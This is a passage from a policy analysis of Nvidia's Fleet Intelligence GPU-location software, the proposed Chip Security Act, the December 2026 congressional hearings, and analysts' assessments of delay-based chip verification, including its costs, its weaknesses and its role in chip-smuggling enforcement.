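The requirement doesn't cover the other 37,000 GPUs in the example, and their owners can still decline to install the software. If 2,000 of these GPUs are diverted, the rate is about 5%, the same as before anyone enrolled. Smugglers could also avoid the requirement by changing their cover story. A shell company that used to pose as a cloud startup could pose as an engineering firm or a private research laboratory, and claim to be buying GPUs for its own use. If all the diversion moved to buyers outside the requirement, 5,000 of their 40,000 GPUs would be diverted, or one in eight.

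This shift would make smuggling somewhat harder. An unknown engineering firm that orders 3,000 GPUs for its own use should look stranger to a salesperson than a neocloud placing the same order. In the five countries, the firm would also have to explain the order to BIS in a license application. The requirement would probably push smugglers to place smaller orders through more front companies, which is slower and more expensive, and to move to countries where exporters don't need a license.

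The requirement also would not cover chips already in China. Nobody there has to enroll a smuggled H100, and imposing the requirement on Malaysian neoclouds would not recover it. Applying the requirement to past purchases could at least reveal which companies cannot account for the chips they bought. That would make the treatment of existing customers one of the most important details Nvidia left out.

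## How governments and lawmakers responded

Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is a company policy that it could relax at any time. The Chip Security Act would make verification a legal condition of exporting AI chips. Members of Congress were already working on the bill in May 2025, seven months before Nvidia confirmed its software, and both supporters and opponents of the bill have since had to consider that software.

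### What the Chip Security Act would require

About a week after Cotton introduced the bill in the Senate, eight representatives from both parties introduced it in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The provisions below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version he filed on 28 June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defense bill.

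The Secretary of Commerce would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow a reliable check of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That means any country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and any other country the Secretary adds. Several kinds of mechanism would qualify:

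- **Inspection:** periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.
- **Company attestation:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organization the Secretary considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips.
- **Delay-based signals:** "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware.
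- **Anything else** that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The bill uses "attestation" to mean an assurance from a company, which the company could give without installing any software on its GPUs. In Fleet Intelligence, the word means a signature from the chip.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might require pings from a new neocloud in Malaysia but accept a statement from Microsoft about its data center in Norway. Exporters would not necessarily have to use delay measurements, although many summaries describe the bill as a tracking mandate.

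The bill covers chips designed or marketed for data centers. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors, most network chips, and any chip inside the United States. It also exempts companies that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs, as Taiwan's TSMC does for Nvidia. The draft does not name the companies that must comply, so the Commerce Department would have to clarify who they are when it writes the regulations. Nvidia would presumably do much of the work, since it designs most of the chips and already has the software.

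Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and make anyone in the supply chain provide that information. It could then compare a neocloud's purchases with the GPUs the neocloud reports on, which Nvidia has not promised to do. But Commerce would not have to keep the record, and the requirement applies to exports and transfers, so it would not automatically cover chips that have been in a foreign data center since 2024.

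Supporters have offered exporters the prospect of easier sales in return for location verification. The findings in the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggest that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. Huizenga's 2026 version calls for Commerce to recommend such changes but does not require it to make them.

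### How the deadlines moved

The bill has become slower and less strict since May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the differences are plain from the wording, and Huizenga's June version contains another:

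| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Exporters report failed checks and tampering to BIS | Required, within 180 days | Required, within 1 year | Optional for Commerce to include in its rule, due within 1 year |
| Commerce finishes its first study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
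| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Must | May | May |

The change to reporting could matter more than the extra months, because a location check is of little use to BIS if nobody has to report failures to it. Commerce could still require reporting in its final rule, but an administration that wanted to spare exporters the trouble could leave that requirement out.

The March version also called for mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June version ties the requirement to recommendations that Commerce would send Congress within 210 days of enactment. Commerce would then have until day 270 to propose regulations and until the end of the year to make them final. The Commerce Secretary could waive any of the requirements after finding, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but would have to give Congress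 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require a basic mechanism and until about the end of 2030 to require a stronger one. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga has said that the bill benefited from "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration. His statement is consistent with Rehman's assumption but does not show who asked for which change.

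Rehman's other main complaint is that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. An operator who knew the date could borrow or move servers before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could require surprise visits, but the bill does not oblige it to.

### Kill switches and hardware changes

Huizenga's version specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a feature that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places. The bill specifies the same for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware and for mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

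The bill would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. That is a little weaker than a ban, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. A foreign buyer worried about American control might want that stronger wording restored.

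Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Chip Security Act's original cosponsors, had wanted to go much further. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters earlier in May 2025 that he was planning a bill to have regulators write rules for tracking chips and for stopping them from booting without a proper export license. The Chip Security Act included tracking but not the boot restriction.

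CSIS also notes that the draft postponed more invasive measures, including telemetry, until after a feasibility study. Fleet Intelligence already collects telemetry every minute by default. A customer that objects to sharing its GPUs' utilization with Nvidia might therefore prefer a law that requires only a location check over Nvidia's own requirement.

### The attempt to add it to the defense bill

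The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both describe bipartisan support.

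In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, said in support of the bill that exporters needed confidence that their chips would not reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the bill would carry out the location-verification part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, although the plan had only recommended looking into such features.

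Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes it nearly every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might otherwise never get a vote. Huizenga filed his amendment in June, though filing an amendment does not put it into the bill. The House passed its defense bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate's version was still stalled, MeriTalk reported. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for their version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

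Opponents wanted a defense bill without chip measures. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that such a bill would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused Huang of successfully lobbying to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defense bill. She said she and her colleagues were working to pass them this time.

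On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled for the first time that he backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico passage quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The passage does not list the bills, so it is unclear whether his support extends to the Chip Security Act.

As of early December 2026, the act was not law. Negotiators expected to release the final defense bill that month. If they leave the act out and Congress does not pass it separately, it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

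### The argument over feasibility

When lawmakers introduced the act, they said the technology for it already existed. Foster told Reuters that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia had not confirmed this publicly at the time.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, opposed the act in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, had confirmed three months earlier that it was building software to estimate which country a GPU is in. That software made "infeasible" hard to defend, although the association also speaks for companies that have no such software, and its members don't have to agree with everything it publishes.

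The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, argued against a similar letter from technology and semiconductor trade associations by quoting Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". The Action Fund also said that adding a location check would require little technical change, because chips already send out readings such as temperature and power use.

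That letter demanded that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. The complaint is fair, but the bill lets requirements vary by region, so Commerce could begin with the countries where diversion is most common and publish the error rates before expanding to other countries.

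Foster then said Nvidia had privately conceded the point. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Newsroom America summarized on 13 November 2026, that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions. He recalled them saying, "yeah, of course we can do this," but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

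This account is Foster's recollection, and as a cosponsor he wants the bill to pass. By "this," an engineer could have meant that Nvidia can measure the delay to a server, or that it can meet every duty in the bill for every customer. The account is still plausible, because Nvidia had already confirmed the software and the bill would accept inspections, which Nvidia also carries out. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. That makes it more believable that Nvidia's engineers thought a broad rollout was possible, but it doesn't confirm what they told Foster.

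### From a voluntary tool to a working mandate

Fleet Intelligence shows that an American chip designer can put monitoring software on more than 100,000 GPUs without changing the hardware. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody could comply with a software requirement. But customers chose to use it, so their experience does little to show whether a mandate would catch smugglers.

Customers who install the agent to prevent breakdowns have no reason to feed it false data, but a mandate would also apply to owners who do. Nvidia has not published any test of Fleet Intelligence against an owner trying to cheat, or an error rate for its location estimates. The industry association therefore has better support for calling the 
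technology "untested" than for calling it "infeasible".

The equipment has gaps too. The bill would cover new exports of the H200, which cannot use attestation in Fleet Intelligence. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in data-center GPUs, would need its own software or a different mechanism.

Following up on failed checks might be the largest cost. As a hypothetical example, suppose a mandate covers 3 million GPUs abroad and 0.5% of them fail a check each month for innocent reasons, such as a broken part or a network fault. If operators explain 95% of those 15,000 failures within a grace period, BIS would still have 750 to review each month, in addition to any real smuggling cases. It would need more staff or a good way of choosing which cases to pursue.

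A mandate could work despite the weaknesses of the voluntary version. Even if the software were no better than it is today, a legal duty to report would make a missing report suspicious and would cover the private laboratories, universities and other buyers that Nvidia's neocloud requirement leaves out.

The bill requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Nvidia can hardly argue that software it already offers customers is infeasible, so Fleet Intelligence helps set a minimum standard. It could also become the maximum, at least for the first few years, if Commerce accepts whatever Nvidia offers on that date.

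### China's accusations

Chinese officials worried that Washington would make chips traceable. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell to China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, and it told the company to submit supporting documents.

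Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It repeated the denial in its August 2025 blog post.

The regulator gave no technical evidence that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Its suspicion about tracking had some basis, since Foster had told Reuters in May that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The shutdown claim was much weaker. Foster wanted regulators to write rules that would stop unlicensed chips from booting, but this was a proposal for future chips and didn't show that the H20 could already be switched off from abroad. Nvidia's denial that it could is credible, although Nvidia had a large market at stake and outsiders can't inspect everything in a GPU.

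The regulator also had a commercial reason to express suspicion publicly. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and doubts about the H20 served that goal whether or not they were justified.

The regulator does not appear to have responded publicly to the December 2025 software or to the neocloud requirement of November 2026. China restricted local purchases of Nvidia chips before the software became public, so the restriction can't have been a reaction to it.

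The neocloud requirement could still cause a direct conflict. Read literally, it covers a Chinese company that rents out lawfully bought H200s, because that company is a neocloud outside the United States. Nvidia would then have to demand that the company install the agent. Nvidia has not said whether it will apply the requirement in China.

The Chip Security Act would face the same difficulty. Huizenga's version directs the Commerce Department to be flexible in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, as China's do. Location checks also can't detect when a chip licensed for China is diverted within the country. If Nvidia lawfully sold an H200 to an online retailer in Shanghai, and the retailer passed it to a military laboratory across town, a ping would still place the chip in Shanghai. An inspection might uncover the transfer, if the Chinese authorities allowed one.

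### The hearings of December 2026

By December 2026, Congress was more interested in whether it could trust Nvidia than in how the company's software worked. The immediate cause was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider. US agencies and congressional committees are investigating whether it diverted chips to China and what Nvidia knew. The allegations remain unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

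House members questioned Huang in private on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. Nvidia said he answered questions for about 15 hours in total and that its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified separately for 10 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026).

Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to the senators as a new technology that Nvidia had developed and deployed "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). At the service's launch in May, Nvidia had described it as a way to keep GPUs healthy. The claim that it helps detect smuggling is defensible for GPUs that customers enroll, but the claim about prevention is weaker because the software cannot stop anyone from moving a server, though the risk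 of discovery may deter some people.

Huang also told the committee that Nvidia had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security, and pledged to share information about possible diversion with the government. Nvidia said that week that it had formed a global intelligence team to monitor supply chains. It also set out a framework saying that chipmakers should make sure their customers comply with export controls, and that chips' identities and locations should be verifiable. The framework is close in principle to the requirements in the Chip Security Act. The main difference is that Nvidia would decide how to verify its customers' chips and when to cut a customer off.

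Scott was skeptical of leaving that to companies. In his opening statement, he asked whether they could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He later told Huang that export-control bills from committee members belonged in the defense bill and that he hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting the legislation, according to an edited transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). When Scott asked about smuggling, Huang said that chips could leak out along the supply chain even if Nvidia complied fully with the law, so it needed to work with the government.

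Warren pressed Huang on his earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His defense depends on what Nvidia knew at the time. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that lawmakers from both parties have asked for evidence of what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and that a Republican senator has demanded the relevant letters from the Commerce Department.

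Fleet Intelligence might not have settled the Megaspeed question. Nvidia's inspectors became suspicious over servers that were still in their boxes, and a boxed server has no power, so it cannot run an agent or answer a ping. It would look the same in Nvidia's records as a server that had gone to China, so someone would still have had to open the boxes.

Senator Thom Tillis asked for a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the rules under the Chip Security Act. Scott replied that Lutnick had agreed to testify before the committee in an open session.

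## How analysts judged the design

CSET published its assessment of location checks in September 2026, two months before Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds. The researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, concluded that the United States could deploy such checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them. But the researchers also found significant shortcomings, which they thought had received too little attention.

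### How CSET compared the methods

Feldgoise explained the comparison to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview CSET published on 30 October. The researchers considered five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, network-based methods (which infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to) and delay-based methods. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based methods met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

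Other researchers had found similar weaknesses. IAPS noted in 2024 that someone could fake a GPS signal for as little as about $200. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

To choose between the two remaining methods, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. All the scenarios depend on the ranges of costs and smuggling rates that the researchers chose, so the large number of them is weaker evidence than it may seem. The result is still plausible, because inspectors have to travel to every site, while one server in Singapore can check every chip in the area. The advantage of delay-based checks should therefore grow as companies install more chips.

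A failed delay check does not recover a chip or prove a crime, so CSET recommends a central delay-based system with physical inspections to follow up its leads. Avellar and Grunewald independently suggest the same order, with video or on-site inspections when a delay check turns up something odd. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement could not stop all smuggling and that the aim was to find and break up large rings. The checks might also deter some smugglers, but he called the size of that effect "unknowable".

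CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, rather than immediately requiring the delay-based system. Industry could then test different designs, and BIS could later require the best one or keep the choice open. In practice, companies would have only two methods to choose from at first, unless someone fixed the security problems of the others.

### The four criteria applied to Fleet Intelligence

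CSET's criteria apply to methods, so how Fleet Intelligence rates depends on which method Nvidia uses. If Nvidia's servers time their messages to the GPUs, as an Nvidia official told Reuters, the software uses the kind of method CSET prefers. If it copies the location from the customer's compute zone, it is an inventory management tool. If it looks up the server's IP address, it uses network-based geolocation. CSET found both inventory management tools and network-based geolocation insufficiently secure.

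Nvidia's documents mostly describe an inventory tool with a strong check of the chip's identity. The ratings below are based on those documents and the ordinary meaning of the criteria, and are not CSET's.

| Criterion | Evidence in favor | Evidence against | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability: can an outsider check the answer? | Newer GPUs sign a challenge, and Nvidia signs its inventory reports | Customers declare their compute zones, and Nvidia has not explained how it determines a location | Good for identity, poor for location |
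| Accuracy: is the location precise enough? | The record has fields for country and coordinates | Nvidia has published no error rate | Unknown |
| Security: can a dishonest owner fool it? | The signing key is inside the GPU | The owner controls the server and can alter the agent, and Nvidia does not describe the GPU as signing its location | Weak for location |
| Repeatability: can the check run again and again? | By default, the agent reports every minute and requests attestation daily | The customer can lengthen the intervals or turn attestation off | Good while the owner cooperates |

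Nvidia could improve the first two ratings by publishing more. If it explained how the service determines location, outsiders could judge whether the answer is worth checking, and testing the service on servers in known places would give an error rate. Security is harder to improve because it depends on who is trying to cheat and how much effort they will make.

IAPS distinguishes three kinds of opponent. The first is very afraid of being caught, such as an international company under close supervision, and IAPS thinks even an easily fooled method would probably be secure enough for this group. The second cheats secretly and has to keep its false locations consistent all the time, so one mistake can expose it. The third does not care about being caught. Fleet Intelligence should work reasonably well on the first group and may catch some of the second, but the third can remove the agent.

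IAPS compares imperfect verification to a spam filter, which catches lazy spammers even though skilled ones get through. The comparison works less well for an opt-in service, because spammers cannot opt out of the filter.

An opponent who stays enrolled could also interfere with the timing. Adding delay is easy, but it only makes a strict distance limit less informative. A smuggler would gain more by making a chip look closer than it is. IAPS worries about "dark fiber", spare cable an operator can use as a private line. Messages on it avoid the internet's congestion and detours, so a distant chip answers sooner than the verifier expects. This could fool a system that compares delays with typical values, but not one that allows for the full speed of light in fiber, which is another reason to find out which calculation Nvidia uses.

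It would be worse if a smuggler could extract a GPU's key before shipping the GPU to China, because a computer in Malaysia could then keep answering quickly for it. In AI Frontiers, James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, said that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where it is small and hard to remove. Tee and Happel still consider extraction by somebody with physical access a real risk, so they propose identifying GPUs by their hardware fingerprints. The attack probably costs too much for somebody moving a few servers, but a state-backed buyer with thousands of GPUs and a good laboratory might find it worthwhile.

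According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), CSET also considered which part of the system should sign the answer. Signing in ordinary software is cheapest but least secure. New hardware would be most secure but would not help with chips that customers already have. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. Nvidia's attestation is already closer to the more secure options, since the GPU signs with its own key. The remaining work is to make the signature support a claim about location, for example by timing it.

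Fleet Intelligence's clearest advantage over visits by inspectors is repeatability, but Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. A company that diverts its GPUs before plugging them in never creates a suspicious reading. Detecting the diversion would require setting a deadline for the first check and comparing the results with delivery records.

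Nvidia uses both methods that passed CSET's test, if its service really measures delay. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that the company is combining the software with physical checks at customers' sites. TechRadar calls the tracking "hardware-level" in its headline, which is wrong because the agent is software that customers install. Combining software with physical checks is sensible, but CSET wanted someone other than the seller to run the servers.

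### Who should run the checks

CSET divides location verification into two jobs. The first is to know where each chip is supposed to be, verify that it is there, and report it if it isn't, even after several resales. CSET wants a single organization to be responsible for this, and says it could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The second job is to operate the landmark servers that measure the delay and the servers that collect the results. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS do this, "to avoid conflicts of interest".

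Nvidia currently sells the chips, runs the service, checks the GPUs' signatures, stores the results and inspects the sites. It also decides what happens to a customer that fails a check.

Suppose 400 GPUs stop reporting at a neocloud that has a large order pending. Nvidia can accept the explanation that a network switch failed, or it can send inspectors and hold up the order. Accepting the explanation is cheaper and keeps the customer happy, and outsiders may never learn that Nvidia had a choice. Nvidia can be lenient without falsifying anything, by allowing a long grace period, setting a high threshold for suspicion, or leaving the location method too vague for a failure to mean much.

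Nvidia reportedly sold to Megaspeed after putting it on a block list, so this worry is not just theoretical. Nvidia denies wrongdoing, and the episode does not show that it ignored a location check, but it helps explain why lawmakers might not want to depend on a seller's judgment about its own large customers.

Export law can also give a less careful seller a reason not to collect location readings. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites General Prohibition 10, a US rule that restricts dealings in an item once a company knows, or has reason to know, of an export violation involving it. A suspicious reading could give Nvidia reason to know, and it might then have to stop servicing the machine and investigate. The rule does give a careful company a reason to act on such readings.

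Nvidia's conflict of interest can also hurt customers, because controlling both the supply of GPUs and the test of compliance gives it a lot of power over them. Tom's Hardware reported in November that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. If Nvidia wrongly flags a provider's GPUs, the provider has nowhere obvious to appeal. A third party could collect only the location results, without the utilization figures that Nvidia receives.

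There are good reasons to leave the work to Nvidia, though. Nvidia issues the certificates for its GPUs' keys, knows what their firmware should look like, and can add a feature through an ordinary update. Its agent is already on more than 100,000 GPUs, and the company has sales records and working relationships with server makers and customers. Engineers may be more willing to accept a tool that also helps them find overheating chips than one that exists only to inform a US agency. Nvidia can also refuse to sell to a customer that won't cooperate, which an independent operator could not do.

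Nvidia could also start sooner than accredited auditors could. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out the checks they describe, but that no accreditation system for auditors exists yet. BIS would have to write standards, choose operators and supervise them, and its staff already has too much to do. Nvidia's service would be better than two years without any checks.

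The argument about keys is weaker than it appears, because a third party can check a GPU's signature without the GPU's secret key. It needs Nvidia's public certificates, the list of expected firmware values and a current list of revoked certificates. Nvidia already offers a tool that lets customers check signatures on their own machines, so letting an outside operator do the same should pose little technical difficulty. The operator would still depend on Nvidia for firmware and updates, but it could send the challenges, time the answers and keep the results itself.

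An independent network would also serve more than one manufacturer. If AMD and Nvidia each ran their own landmark servers near every large data-center region, they would duplicate the work, and BIS would receive results calculated in different ways. A shared operator could apply one threshold to every chip.

Certification would not remove all conflicts of interest. If exporters chose and paid the operator, the operator would have a reason to please them, as auditors have with the companies they audit. To reduce that incentive, BIS could pay the operator itself or assign operators to exporters. Some potential contractors also stand to gain from the policy. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) calls on Congress to make location verification a core part of export controls, and GeoComply sells location verification. The paper's technical claims could still be right, but BIS should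 test them before buying anything.

CSET's division of the work seems better for a permanent system. Nvidia would maintain the chips' firmware and the agent, a certified operator would run the servers, and failures would go to BIS with no chance for Nvidia to filter them. In the meantime, Nvidia could partly address the concern by letting an auditor see its unedited results and its reasons for any alerts it dismisses. Nvidia has published the agent's code, but that does little to resolve a conflict over how it interprets the results.

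### What analysts believed before Nvidia's announcement

Well before Nvidia confirmed its software in December 2025, researchers had argued that delay-based checks were practical. In 2024, IAPS suggested that chip designers take the initiative and try them on chips at particularly high risk of diversion. It left open whether manufacturers or government agencies should verify locations, and what oversight would prevent misuse.

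In June 2025, CNAS proposed that owners prove their chips were not in China, which put more of the burden on the owners. CNAS expected the results to show how much smuggling was going on and which exporters had handled the missing chips. It also suggested making the proof a condition of import, which would also have dealt with the problem of owners choosing not to opt in. Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence without such a condition.

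The best evidence that the idea worked was a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 that used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. Transformer mentions the demonstration without saying who ran it, gives no error rate, and describes no attempt to cheat the system. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the parts work together but weak evidence that they would stop a smuggler. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also cites a demonstration on H100s in support of the Chip Security Act.

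Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months, while critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. The critics' figure matters only if the checks need new hardware. In AI Frontiers, Petrie, who had worked on firmware at Intel, thought an update would be enough and would take little work. Nvidia's software later became generally available about five months after the company confirmed it. That supports the shorter estimate for monitoring software, but not yet for timed, signed answers, which Nvidia has not documented.

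### What the servers would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later attributed a much higher estimate to the same institute, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

Most of the difference comes from the assumptions about servers. In 2024, IAPS expected to need several dozen at most, because it only wanted to show that chips were outside restricted countries. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-center fees and maintenance, and called these figures "extremely tentative". For 36 servers over three years, the total is $270,000 to $810,000, which fits the headline estimate.

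Transformer gives no breakdown of the $25,000, which is roughly four to twelve times the earlier annual cost per server. That figure may include staff, better security or more expensive connections. It conflicts with the IAPS estimate of under $1 million, which covers setting up and maintaining the whole system. Transformer mistakenly applies the IAPS estimate to the firmware update alone, which would make the two figures parts of one budget.

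R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, reports that CSET's range is 39 to 500 landmark servers. The low end is close to IAPS's original assumption, and the high end matches the later one. The table combines that range with both estimates of annual running costs and excludes setup costs.

| Number of servers | At $2,000 to $6,500 each | At $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
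| 39 | $78,000 to $254,000 a year | $975,000 a year |
| 100 | $200,000 to $650,000 a year | $2.5 million a year |
| 500 | $1 million to $3.25 million a year | $12.5 million a year |

The highest figure for the servers, $12.5 million, is 160 times the lowest, but it is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. The same sum would buy 250 H100s at the smuggler's price of $50,000 each. The cost of the servers is therefore a poor reason to reject the idea. A full program would also have to pay for firmware, customer support and investigations of failed checks, which would help explain why CSET calls the cost "non-trivial". Renting existing servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could save money, but a poorly connected server could add delay and make its results less useful.

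### Security and usefulness

In a commentary for the R Street Institute, Mark Dalton argues that location checks could make AI chips less secure. He is concerned about the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the system that uses attestation keys to prove a chip's identity and protects data even if the server's operating system is compromised. He says that adding a communication path to this environment would create a vulnerability and defeat its purpose. He also warns that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or manipulate network delays.

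Dalton is right that new firmware can introduce new flaws, and that a mandate would spread any flaw across many chips. But a location check doesn't have to connect the protected environment directly to the internet, because a timed version of Nvidia's attestation could keep using the server as a go-between. The size of the extra risk depends on the firmware, which independent experts should test before BIS requires it.

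An attack on the landmark servers would interrupt the checks but not the GPUs' work, unless someone had linked the checks to a kill switch. A smuggler might still benefit, by moving chips during the outage and blaming the attack for the missing readings. Using several servers run by different hosting companies would reduce that risk.

Dalton's point about ambiguous areas is harder to answer. A buyer could put smuggled chips somewhere that a verifier can't distinguish from a permitted location. For example, Hanoi is only about 320 km from the Chinese city of Nanning. If a server in Hanoi gets a reply after 4 ms, the GPU must be within 400 km, so it could be in either city. More servers and better connections would narrow the area, but chips near a border may always need occasional inspections.

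Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. The size of Fleet Intelligence suggests that this is too pessimistic about collecting data, although it doesn't show that the resulting locations are reliable. Enforcement can also work with daily checks instead of real-time tracking.

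The other objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it, is stronger. Avellar and Grunewald accept this limit and treat a chip's location, user and use as three things to verify separately. They recommend identifying users with software that searches company records for hidden owners, and checking uses by comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business. This seems better than abandoning location checks, which address physical smuggling that other checks can miss.

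### Would tracking drive buyers to Chinese chips?

Critics also argue that tracking could defeat the larger American goal of getting other countries to build their AI systems on American hardware. If foreign governments come to see that hardware as a means of surveillance, some may buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier, which would give China's chip industry money and experience. Transformer describes this risk, and CSIS warns that building enforcement into chips may push buyers toward suppliers outside the United States.

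The commentary from China's Fudan University warns that if Washington made tracking a condition of a license exception, research institutions in Europe or Asia might have to disclose the location of their servers and the status of their chips to American regulators. An institution could lose the exception if its equipment was moved from the approved site or put to an unapproved use. The warning suits China's interest in selling its own chips, but a European university could reasonably have the same concern.

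Some critics have compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a backdoor into encrypted communications. Supporters told AI Frontiers that iPhones already have location features and that a delay-based check would reveal neither the customer's data nor the chip's exact location. This defense applies less well to Fleet Intelligence, which also reports power use, utilization and serial numbers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the bill's promise not to require a kill switch.

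The more persuasive reply is that tracking could let buyers get more American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that, without tracking, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that create demand for Chinese alternatives and larger exports that allow more smuggling. AI Frontiers suggests that verification could make it easier to sell chips to "swing states", which have good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

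That bargain depends on Washington making exports easier. So far, Nvidia is asking foreign neoclouds to accept the monitoring before they know what they will get in return.

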